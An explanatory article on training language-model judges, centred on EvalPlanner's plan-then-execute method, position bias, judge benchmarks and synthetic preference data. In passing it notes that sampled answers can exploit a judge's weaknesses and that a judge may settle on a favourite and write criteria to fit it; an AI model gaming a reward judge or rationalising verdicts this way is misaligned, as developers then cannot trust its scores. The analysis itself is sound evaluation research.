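# Training Language Models to Judge by Planning the Evaluation First

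## How language models judge other models' answers

A language-model judge, or judge, is a language model that assesses other models' answers. It receives an instruction with one or more answers and returns a verdict, either a choice of the better answer or a score. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and systematically compared these verdicts with human ratings. They tried it because no simple program can check most open-ended answers, and human raters are slow and expensive.

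Early judges were general-purpose models given a carefully worded prompt. Developers have since begun to train models to judge, including how they reason before giving a verdict. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, EvalPlanner, at Meta. An EvalPlanner judge writes an evaluation plan for the instruction, uses it to assess the answers, and then decides.

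### What judges are for

Zheng and colleagues originally used language models as judges for benchmarking, which is still a common use. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes a set of 220 knowledge-work tasks called GDPval-AA in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A panel of judges compares the models' finished files two at a time, and the wins and losses determine the models' Elo ratings, as in chess. Critics worry that such comparisons reward polish. Remeli and Hardt (2026) found in *Correct Looks Better* that where the right answers are known, rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. But a ranking averages over many verdicts, so a judge can rank models well and still get many individual pairs wrong.

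Single verdicts matter more when a judge has to choose among several answers sampled from one model for the same prompt. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the trade-off in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Sampling more answers raises the chance that at least one is correct, but also the chance that one exploits a weakness in the model choosing among them.

Judges also supply rewards in training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the judge scores it, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A program can do the scoring when the outcome is checkable, as with code that has test cases. For everything else, developers traditionally trained models on large amounts of human annotation to output only a numerical score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model series from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes replacing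 those models with a judge guided by rubrics, which are lists of separately checkable criteria. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles.

### One answer or two

A pairwise judge sees two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one, though some prompts also allow a tie. A pointwise judge sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 0 to 10.

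The number of pairs a pairwise judge must compare rises roughly with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, while a pointwise judge would need only ten calls or a hundred. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that a pointwise judge may miss small differences between two particular answers, and that its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how judges grade mathematics solutions, associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences and pointwise judging with work that needs a score meaningful on its own, such as marking a student's solution.

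A pointwise judge can also compare two answers by scoring each one separately and picking the one with the higher score. It is harder to get scores from a pairwise judge, because A can be better than B even if both are bad.

### A number or a written argument

Many systems that score answers, such as scalar reward models, take a prompt and an answer and output a single number without writing any text. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build a scalar reward model. Developers copy a language model, replace the final layers that would produce the next word with one that produces a number, and train the result on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Training pushes the marked answer's number above the other's. The gap between the two numbers then indicates how likely a person is to prefer one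 answer over the other.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows how little a developer can learn from a single score. A scalar reward model scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. The second wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" and scored 4.47. The third repeated the error at greater length and scored highest, at 4.66. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model failed to detect the error or gave more weight to length.

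A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before it decides. This takes extra computation on every run, but developers hope it improves the verdicts, and it gives them a text to inspect, though the verdict may not actually depend on that text. Researchers often call such a judge a generative reward model, but definitions vary. *RightDiff* (2026) reserves the term for models that write a judgement before stating a preference, and puts off-the-shelf models with a judging prompt in a separate family. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, includes prompted judges as well as hybrids that write a critique and then output a number.

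*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests how much written reasoning helps in a fairly clean comparison of three small Qwen 3 models, which can work with reasoning switched on or off. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by more than twice as much as seven worked examples in the prompt did. Reasoning took less than twice the baseline's computation, while the examples took roughly eight times as much as the baseline. Even with reasoning on, the smallest model did no better than guessing on the hardest chat comparisons. On safety questions, a hand-written rubric beat free reasoning at the two larger sizes, which suggests that what a judge is told to look for matters as well as whether it reasons.

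### Labels without reasons

To train a judge to reason well, developers need examples or some measure of good reasoning, and neither is readily available. Labels on answers are more plentiful. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer, gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. Each vote records a choice without the reasons for it. Saha and colleagues say reasoning judges are difficult to train because expert labels for code or mathematics are costly to collect and, even where they exist, don't include the steps that led to them.

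The usual substitute has been evaluation instructions written by developers, who must write new ones for each domain. For example, a judge needs to assess an essay's relevance and clarity, but check each step of a mathematics solution. A judge that handles arbitrary requests will also receive tasks for which nobody has written instructions.

Developers have three main ways to train a judge, and each needs different material. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts, so it requires good examples. Preference learning uses pairs of texts with one marked as better. EvalPlanner uses a version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the preferred text's probability relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts like the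 high-reward ones more probable.

For a judge, a label on the answers is enough to compute that reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. Because this rule checks only the verdict, a lucky guess after a muddled analysis gets the same reward as a correct verdict backed by a sound argument.

### Position bias

A well-known defect of pairwise judges is position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 preferred an answer from GPT-3.5 to one from another model, Vicuna-13B, when the GPT-3.5 answer came first, but preferred Vicuna's when the answers were swapped.

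Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs on which a judge picks the better answer both times when shown the pair twice, once in each order. Imagine a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first. If it saw 100 pairs once, each in a random order, it would be right about half the time without reading the answers. If it saw every pair in both orders, it would be right once and wrong once on each, so its position-consistent accuracy would be zero. The table adds two more imaginary judges.

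| Imaginary judge | Expected accuracy in one random order | Expected position-consistent accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 25% |
| Recognises the better answer in 60% of pairs, picks the first answer in the rest | 80% | 60% |

Random guessing scores 25% on the stricter measure, position-consistent accuracy, so a score of 50% is better than it looks.

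Newer models still have the bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, each kept to about a tenth of its article's length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first one when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after.

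Not all judges favour the first answer, although most in the 2023 study did, so a developer can't correct for position bias with one fixed adjustment. *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, found that Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked the second candidate in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to even, picking the second in both orders 68 times and the first 38 times.

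Some of these figures come from pairs of answers deliberately chosen to be close in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest in such cases, and Zarei and colleagues interpret it as a fallback when a judge finds little else to separate two summaries. The choice of judge also makes a large difference. On a sample of 1,120 answer pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the order of the answers produced mismatched verdicts in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for the older Llama3-8B-Instruct.

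Reasoning reduces position bias but doesn't remove it. In the 4-billion-parameter model that Jayarao and colleagues tested, reasoning raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped from about 83% to 91%. Zarei and colleagues got a larger effect by changing the protocol. They let the judge declare two summaries equal and had it reflect on them criterion by criterion, which reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Pointwise judges avoid the problem because they never see the two answers together. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) call them consistent by design in *J1*.

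A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, though. One that always prefers the longer answer will pass every swap test. Such a bias is plausible, since the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs in the Guardian study before the lengths were evened out. Position-consistent accuracy guards against both inconsistency and consistent error only because it also requires a label for the better answer, and the quality of that label depends on the benchmark.

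### Five benchmarks

Saha and colleagues tested EvalPlanner on five benchmarks, and Whitehouse and colleagues used the same five for J1, a family of judges trained with reinforcement learning. Each item in these benchmarks has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. For three of the benchmarks, both teams showed each pair of answers in only one order, chosen at random.

RewardBench contains about 3,000 pairs of answers in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions and subtly different instructions, safety, and reasoning. A typical item pairs working code with buggy code, or a refusal with a harmful reply, and the judge is correct if it prefers the answer marked as better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with newly collected human prompts.

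Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first uses Chatbot Arena visitors' votes as labels, leaving out ties, so a judge is correct when it agrees with the visitor who voted. The second draws on five existing tests with checkable solutions, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. It pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge must pick the right one.

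RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one that contains a subtle error. For safety prompts, it pairs an appropriate response with an inappropriate one. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The judge should choose the correct answer in all nine style combinations, which are hard when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

The remaining two benchmarks use position-consistent accuracy. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) consists of 350 pairs of answers to questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one objectively correct and one incorrect. The idea is that a model that cannot reliably answer a question correctly will also have trouble recognising a correct answer. Using the same model to write both answers keeps differences in writing style from revealing which one is correct.

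FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs of answers to instructions with up to five constraints, such as a length limit or a required word. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, but only one meets every constraint, and the judge must pick it. Saha and colleagues built this benchmark themselves, partly to test whether a judge can plan for several constraints at once, so of the five benchmarks it is the closest to what EvalPlanner was designed to do.

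## Splitting the reasoning into a plan, its execution and a verdict

Zheng and colleagues' prompt for pairwise judging lists the same six qualities for every question: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. EvalPlanner's judge instead writes a new plan for each instruction. Several earlier methods tried something similar with prompts alone, but their designers fixed the form of the plan in advance.

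### Earlier decompositions

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) divided a judgement into separate calls to one model. Three of its six authors later worked on EvalPlanner. In the first call, the model saw only the question and wrote up to five criteria, such as relevance and clarity for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. It then scored both answers from 1 to 5, using a separate call for each criterion, and a program added up the scores. The program repeated the scoring with the order of the answers swapped and declared a tie if the two results disagreed.

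The model chose the criteria, but the designers set the maximum number, the scale and the equal weights. With equal weights, a program that gives wrong output can outrank one that works. If the faulty program scores 1 for correctness and 5 each for readability and efficiency, its total is 11, while a working program with scores of 5, 2 and 3 totals 10.

Saha, Levy and colleagues tested Branch-Solve-Merge on the writing questions in MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions from Zheng and colleagues. Llama-2-70B-chat agreed with human raters 43% of the time with a plain prompt and 55% with Branch-Solve-Merge. Much of that gain probably came from extra computation, since a majority vote over a similar number of ordinary judgements reached 52%. Branch-Solve-Merge had a clearer effect on position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed 52% of verdicts with the plain prompt, 36% with the majority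 vote and 17% with Branch-Solve-Merge.

In one of their baselines, the model wrote criteria as before but assessed them all together in one call, much as an EvalPlanner judge works through its whole plan in one pass. Its agreement with the raters was 43%, the same as with a plain prompt that had no criteria. It did worse than the plain prompt on opening questions (43% against 53%) and better on follow-up questions (43% against 34%). The 2023 result therefore gives little reason to expect a gain from the format alone, at least with a model of that generation.

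At about the same time, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested two ways for a judge to prepare before it saw the answers. It could write criteria for a good answer to the particular instruction, or answer the instruction itself and use that answer as a reference. The test set had 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often while looking more polished. GPT-4 with a few general rules in its prompt averaged 83.7% across the benchmark's five subsets. The gains from preparing were small: the average rose to 84.2% with the criteria, 85.2% with the reference answer and 85.4% with both.

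Checklists constrain the plan further by making every item a yes-or-no question. In CheckEval, a method for judging summaries, people write the items and the score is the share of "yes" answers. In TICK (Cook et al., 2024), a language model writes two to eight items for each instruction. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) compared six ways of generating checklists, including TICK's, across eight judge models. In pairwise comparisons, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, but several judges did better still when they used one only on pairs where their repeated verdicts disagreed. No way of writing checklists was best for all judges and tasks.

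Verification questions come from work on factual errors. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model draft an answer, write questions to check the draft's facts, answer those questions and then revise the draft. For a draft listing politicians born in New York, one question might be where Hillary Clinton was born. The designers fixed the plan's form as a series of factual questions, which the model can write only after seeing the draft.

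### The factorisation

Saha and colleagues left the form of the plan open, so it can contain criteria, a scoring scale, a worked solution, test cases or any mixture of these. But they set a fixed order for the judge's reasoning. The judge writes the plan, then executes it by applying it to the actual answers, and finally gives a verdict. The plan, execution and verdict together make up a trace.

They express this order as a formula for the probability that the judge reaches a particular verdict:

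p(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e p(z | x) · p(e | z, x, a, b) · p(y | e, z, x, a, b)

Here x is the instruction, a and b are the two answers, z is a plan, e is an execution and y is the verdict. The vertical bar means "given". The first factor, p(z | x), is the probability that the judge writes plan z after reading the instruction. The second is the probability that it writes execution e given that plan, the instruction and both answers. The third is the probability of verdict y given everything before it. The two sums run over all possible plans and executions, because many combinations of plan and execution can end in the same verdict.

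As a simplified example of the sum, suppose a judge writes a plan about correctness 70% of the time and a plan about style 30% of the time. Executing the correctness plan leads to a verdict for answer A in 90% of cases, and executing the style plan does so in 40%. The overall probability of a verdict for A is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.75. In practice nobody computes this sum, because there are far too many possible plans. When Saha and colleagues test a judge, it writes a single trace, choosing the most probable next token at each step, so its verdict depends on one plan.

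Most of the formula follows from the rules of probability and would hold for any text in three parts. The first factor also requires the assumption that the judge's plan depends only on the instruction x. Without this assumption, the factor would be p(z | x, a, b), because the plan could also depend on the answers a and b.

The third factor matters less than it appears to, because the judge normally states its verdict at the end of the execution and then repeats it. The formula also doesn't force the execution to follow the plan, because the second factor depends on the answers as well as the plan. A judge could write a sensible plan, ignore it and judge the answers directly.

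### Keeping the answers out of the plan

Saha and colleagues produce the first plans by prompting the seed model, the general-purpose model from which the judge's training starts. The prompt contains the instruction but neither answer. They ask for a plan for assessing answers to that instruction, and the plan can include a step-by-step reference answer where appropriate.

To produce the execution, Saha and colleagues give the seed model a second prompt containing the instruction, both answers and the plan. They tell it to follow the plan step by step, explain how the plan applies to the two answers, and disregard the answers' order and length. The model must finish by choosing A or B, with no option for a tie.

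The model writes the plan without seeing the answers, so that the plan only describes how to evaluate them later. A model that had already read both answers might form a preference and then choose criteria to match. Separating the plan from its execution also makes it possible to sample many executions of the same plan, which the training requires.

Earlier experiments give some evidence that hiding the answers helps. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with pairs of answers, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the ordinary prompt it did so in 14 of 20 trials, even on problems it could solve when asked separately. When told to solve the problem first, with the answers still in view, it failed 6 times and often copied a mistake from one of the answers into its own working. When it solved the problem in a separate call and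 then received its own solution as a reference, it failed 3 times. Twenty trials are too few to be confident that the difference between 6 and 3 is real, but the copied mistakes show that visible answers can contaminate the judge's own solution.

Dhuliawala and colleagues found the same kind of copying when a model checked its own work. They asked Llama 65B for lists such as politicians born in Boston, and 17% of the names it gave were correct. When the model also wrote and answered verification questions in one pass, with its draft in its context, this rose to 29%. It rose to 36% when the model answered the questions in a separate call that left out the draft.

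However, a plan written without seeing the answers may miss the one point on which two otherwise similar answers differ. Later methods vary in whether they show the answers to the rubric writer. In a baseline in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge sees only the user's prompt. It sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, then writes four to seven rubric items. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) shows the rubric writer a set of responses, but limits copying by forbidding items that repeat a response or directly answer the question.

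### A worked example

Saha and colleagues print a full trace for a small extraction task. A short text describes The Phoenix as a child-friendly French pub in the riverside area near the Crowne Plaza Hotel, with a low customer rating and a price above 30 dollars. The user asks for the name and the "eatType" in a set format, without analysis.

Answer A gives the name as The Phoenix and the eatType as "pub", and includes the location and price range. Answer B gives only the same name and eatType.

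The judge's plan has three steps. It will check that an answer gives the requested attributes, that their values match the text, and that nothing is extra or missing. The plan then sets out a reference answer, with "The Phoenix" as the name and "French pub" as the eatType. In the execution, the judge applies the steps in order:

| Step in the plan | Finding on answer A | Finding on answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
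| Are the requested attributes there? | Gives four attributes when the user asked for two | Gives the two requested attributes |
| Do the values match the text? | Name correct, but "pub" lacks "French" | Name correct, but "pub" lacks "French" |
| Is anything extra or missing? | Adds location and price range | Adds nothing |

The judge concludes that both answers have inaccuracies but that B keeps to what the user requested, so it picks B.

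B is the better answer, but the second step is doubtful. "French" more naturally describes the food than the type of establishment, so "pub" is a good value for eatType. The reference answer is arguably wrong, and the judge marks down two correct values for not matching it. The verdict is still right because the mistake counts equally against both answers. If the answers had differed only in that one gave "pub" and the other "French pub", the same plan would have favoured the second for a poor reason. A pointwise judge would also have had trouble, because it would have marked B down without comparing it to an answer with the same penalty.

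The plan also has two smaller flaws. It has no step for the output format the user specified, and its first and third steps catch the same fault in answer A. The overlap does no harm here because the judge weighs the findings in words, but a method that added up scores for each step would have penalised A twice.

### Plans for code, mathematics and safety

Three longer plans in the paper's appendix show how much the form varies. The first is for a programming task, in which a function must split a string such as "( ) (( ))" into its separate groups of brackets. The judge plans to check the function's name and return type, try the user's example, and then try further inputs for which it writes out the expected results. The judge can only produce text, so it has to work out what each test would return by reading the code. Some of the tests are also questionable, because they expect an error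 when brackets are unbalanced. The user had said that every group would be balanced, so a function that solves the stated problem could fail them.

The mathematics plan is mostly a solution. The question is about a triangle inscribed in a circle, with one side as the diameter. The angle at one end of the diameter is 14 degrees, and the task is to find the angle at the other end. The judge uses the fact that the third angle must be 90 degrees to calculate the answer, 76 degrees. It then adds accuracy, completeness and relevance as criteria. Judging an answer then mostly means checking whether it reached 76. This makes the execution easy when the plan's solution is right, as it is here, but an error in that solution would carry over into the assessment of every answer.

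For a request to write a discriminatory joke about people with disabilities, the judge plans to look for respect, empathy and compliance with ethical guidelines. The plan also includes a five-point scale and a model refusal as the reference answer. One of its steps is to send recommendations to the AI assistant's developers, which has no bearing on which answer is better.

### Comparing types of plan

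Saha and colleagues tested whether judges are more accurate when the form of their plans is left open. They compared judges with unconstrained plans to judges whose plans had to be lists of criteria and judges whose plans had to be verification questions. The training instructions came from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the seed model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table shows the judges' RewardBench scores alongside two other results from the same paper.

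| Judge | RewardBench accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Seed model without further training | 84.0 |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2 |
| Trained with plans as lists of criteria | 83.9 |
| Trained with plans as verification questions | 84.8 |
| Trained with unconstrained plans | 86.8 |

On RewardBench, unconstrained plans scored 2.0 points higher than verification questions and 2.9 points higher than lists of criteria. The benchmark has about 3,000 pairs, so the sampling error on each score is roughly 0.6 points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap.

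A judge trained to give only a verdict, with no plan, scored 86.2. That is higher than both constrained plan types and only 0.6 points below the unconstrained type, a difference that could easily be noise. The unconstrained type's score of 86.8 is identical to the one Saha and colleagues report for a judge after supervised fine-tuning alone, so they probably compared the plan types at that stage, before preference training raised accuracy to 90.5. At this earlier stage, the test shows that a badly chosen plan format can lower accuracy, but it gives little evidence that planning works better than giving only a verdict.

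Some of the open format's advantage may come from reference answers, in which case a fixed format that always included one might do as well. The unconstrained prompt explicitly invites a reference answer, which helped more than criteria in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues. The training problems were also all mathematical, and a worked solution is more useful for judging those than a list of desirable qualities.

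### Where the separation weakens

In the formula, the judge plans from the instruction alone. Saha and colleagues enforce this with the planning prompt, but they use that prompt only to make the first round of training data, and the trained judge works differently.

In each training example, the input contains the instruction and both answers, and the trace the judge learns from begins with the plan. The input contains the same things at test time, so the trained judge has both answers in its context before it writes its plan. In the notation above, its plans now come from p(z | x, a, b) and no longer from p(z | x).

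For both training and testing, Saha and colleagues use the standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues, which lists six fixed qualities to judge. The prompt doesn't mention a plan, and it even instructs the judge to begin by comparing the two answers. The judge learns to plan first only from its training examples, which begin with a plan.

In the second round of data generation, Saha and colleagues prompt the partly trained judge with instructions and their answer pairs, sample complete traces, extract the plans and sample new executions of them. The plans in this round therefore come from a model that had the answers in its prompt.

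| Stage | Model that writes the plan | Can it see the answers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First round of training data | Seed model | No |
| Second round of training data | Partly trained judge | Yes |
| Finished judge in use | Fully trained judge | Yes |

The first round probably still has some influence. The seed model wrote the first-round plans without seeing the answers, so a judge that imitates them closely would learn to plan mostly from the instruction. But Saha and colleagues keep only plans that led to a correct verdict at least once, which already favours plans that happen to suit a particular pair of answers. In the second round, the model has read the answers, so it can write a plan to suit them.

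A judge that reads both answers before writing its plan can concentrate on the point where they differ, so this order isn't necessarily bad for accuracy. But it makes the plan less trustworthy as a neutral standard, because the judge could settle on a favourite and then write criteria that the favourite meets. Reference solutions carry a further risk, because a judge that solves a mathematics problem with a wrong answer in view may copy its mistakes, as GPT-4 did when grading answers.

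The restaurant trace comes from a trained judge, and it is hard to tell how much the answers shaped its plan. The check for extra attributes is what separates A from B, but a careful reader could have derived it from the instruction. The phrase "French pub" appears in neither answer, so the judge must have taken it from the user's text. A better test would be to give the trained judge the same instruction with several different pairs of answers and see how much its plan changes.

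## Making training data without human judgements

Training a judge as EvalPlanner does requires pairs of answers with the better one labelled, and traces that reason from a pair to a verdict. Saha and colleagues obtained the labels and traces without hiring anyone to write them. They labelled each pair based on how they had produced its answers, and used language models to write the traces. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues had developed most of this procedure at Meta a few months earlier, in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024).

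### Answers to a slightly different question

For a chat instruction, a model first writes an ordinary answer, which becomes the better answer in the pair. The model is then given both the instruction and this answer, and asked to write a related instruction with a different meaning and answer it well. The new answer becomes the worse one because, although it may read as fluently as the first, it responds to a request the user did not make.

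Zeng and colleagues had built part of their test set the same way. Given an instruction to explain "smaller fish to fry", GPT-4 changed the phrase to "bigger fish to fry". An accurate explanation of the new phrase is a wrong answer to the original instruction.

Wang and colleagues tried simply asking for a bad answer instead, and the resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, against 83.8 with altered instructions. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful, most came out either correct or obviously wrong, which may explain the lower score. A correct answer makes the pair's label false, and a judge learns little from an obviously wrong one.

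Altered instructions can produce false labels too. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 turned a question about why people feel remorse over immoral actions into one about why they feel guilt over unethical behaviour, so a good answer to either would also answer the other. In another example, the supposedly better answer was wrong. A small model gave the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4 as 144, when the correct value is 96. The answer to the related instruction ended with the general formula, 6s². Zeng and colleagues checked every pair by hand and corrected this one, but the automatic procedure has no such check.

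A training example in Wang and colleagues' paper shows how weak a label can be. The user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers give 35% with the same calculation. The judge gives both full marks on four of its five criteria. It picks answer A for using the term "percentage difference", which it rates as more precise than the wording in B.

### Right and wrong solutions

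Math problems with known answers offer a simpler way to make pairs. A model writes several solutions to one problem, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. Each pair combines a solution that reached the right answer, labelled as better, with one that didn't. Wang and colleagues tried this with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Saha and colleagues used the MATH dataset.

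The model makes the mistakes itself while trying to solve the problem, so nobody has to invent them. The label is also more reliable, although faulty reasoning can still lead to a right result. But the approach only works for problems with checkable results, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

The two kinds of pair improve different skills. Saha and colleagues trained one judge on 2,500 MATH instructions and another on 2,500 from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The MATH judge did better on RewardBench's reasoning category (93.4 against 89.3), and the WildChat judge did better on its harder chat category (82.9 against 79.8). The full EvalPlanner training set contains both kinds of pair.

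### The Self-Taught Evaluators loop

Wang and colleagues began with instructions from WildChat. Mixtral, an open model from the company Mistral, sorted them by topic, and the team kept 20,582 that it had classed as reasoning, expecting these to be difficult. Mixtral also wrote both answers in every pair. The seed model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model judges every pair 15 times, with the two answers in random order.
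2. A program discards each judgement whose verdict contradicts the label and keeps one of the remaining judgements at random. If none remains, it drops the pair.
3. The program evens out the number of verdicts for A and for B, so that the model cannot profit from favouring one position.
4. The team fine-tunes the original seed model on the kept judgements. The new model then writes the judgements for the next round.

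Wang and colleagues ran five rounds, with these results on RewardBench:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
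| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and nearly all of it was in the safety and harder chat categories. Reasoning rose by only 2.5 points over the five rounds, even though the team had chosen the instructions for their reasoning content. A majority vote over 32 judgements raised the overall score slightly further, to 88.7.

The team also ran the same loop on HelpSteer2, a dataset with about 10,000 human annotations. Human labels gave a better first round (85.6) but a lower best score (87.0) than the artificial pairs. The artificial pairs matched human labels overall but were clearly worse for reasoning, where every round with human labels scored between 85.1 and 87.8.

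The method is not entirely "self-taught", because Mixtral wrote the answers and the first round of judgements. Llama wrote the judgements from the second round on. When Llama produced both the answers and the judgements, the first round reached 81.4 instead of 83.9. Randomly ordering the answers and balancing the verdicts did not remove position bias. The final judge was right on 91.1% of pairs when the better answer came second and 85.5% when it came first.

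### Artificial and real errors

Ordinary answers tend to go wrong in other ways, such as factual errors, calculation mistakes or a failure to meet one of several constraints. An answer to an altered instruction may contain none of these faults, and a judge could learn to reject it just by checking whether it addresses the original question.

RewardBench is a poor test of whether the judge learned to catch errors other than the kind it was trained on. The judge improved most in the harder chat category, which draws heavily on Zeng and colleagues' test set. In 226 of that set's 419 pairs, the worse answer was written for a related instruction instead of the one given, which is the same kind of error used in the judge's training.

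The gains were smaller on answers not constructed this way. Agreement with human raters on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and position-consistent accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. Saha and colleagues later tested a Self-Taught Evaluator on FollowBenchEval and JudgeBench, where the worse answers are real failed attempts. It scored 46.8 on FollowBenchEval and 48.3 on JudgeBench, compared with 44.4 and 50.3 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without this training. Both benchmarks are small, so the differences could be due to chance.

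The results on RM-Bench were more favourable. The Self-Taught Evaluator scored 73.6 and the untrained model 64.9, even though the benchmark's wrong answers mostly stay on topic. The judge also gained 7 points on the easy comparisons, where style favours the correct answer, so it had learned more than to distrust elaborate formatting. Training on altered instructions evidently teaches a judge more than how to spot irrelevant answers. But there is no sign in the results that it prepares a judge to check several constraints or follow difficult reasoning, which is a good argument for adding pairs with real mistakes, such as those from MATH.

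### Forty traces for each instruction

Saha and colleagues reused 17,588 WildChat pairs from Wang and colleagues' data and made 4,141 new pairs from MATH, using Mixtral to write the solutions. The labels for all 21,729 pairs follow from how a model produced the answers.

For each instruction, they sampled five plans and then eight executions of each plan, four with the answers in one order and four with the order swapped. Each execution ends in a verdict. This produced 40 traces per instruction, or about 870,000 in total. They set the sampling temperature to 0.8, which makes a model's choice of words fairly random, so that the plans and executions would differ.

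This sample is much larger than the 15 judgements in Self-Taught Evaluators, where Wang and colleagues needed one acceptable judgement per pair. Saha and colleagues also use the traces with wrong verdicts, as the rejected texts in preference training.

The extra sampling seems to help. In a smaller experiment with 2,500 MATH instructions, three plans with four executions each gave a RewardBench score of 88.8. Five plans with four executions each gave 89.3, and five plans with eight each gave 90.5. The first gain of 0.5 points is within sampling error, but the total gain of 1.7 points probably isn't. More traces per instruction also meant more training pairs, so it's unclear whether variety or quantity was responsible.

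### What the verdict filter lets through

Both methods sort traces with the verdict filter, which accepts any trace whose verdict matches the label. Nobody has to read the traces, but if a judge guesses between two answers, its traces will pass half the time.

Suppose a judge finds the real reason one answer is better in 60% of its traces and guesses in the other 40%. Out of 100 traces, 60 are right for a good reason and 20 are right by luck. The judge appears 80% accurate, but a quarter of the accepted traces (20 of 80) are lucky guesses. In general, if the judge finds the real reason in a share k of its traces, lucky guesses make up (1 − k) / (1 + k) of the accepted ones.

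| Traces that find the real reason | Correct verdicts | Lucky guesses among accepted traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 0% | 50% | 100% |

The filter is therefore weakest on the hardest pairs, where good examples of reasoning would be most valuable.

Sampling repeatedly until a verdict matches the label can raise the share of lucky guesses in the training set. Suppose the judge fully understands 60 of 100 pairs and can only guess at the other 40. With one trace per pair, the filter accepts 60 sound traces and about 20 lucky ones, so 25% are lucky. With 15 attempts per pair, the chance that every guess is wrong is 1 in 32,768, so practically all 40 hard pairs enter the training set with a lucky trace, and the lucky share rises to 40%.

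Plans pass even more easily. If a plan is so unhelpful that each of its eight executions is a coin flip, at least one will still reach the right verdict 255 times out of 256. A correct verdict from one execution is therefore almost no evidence that the plan is good.

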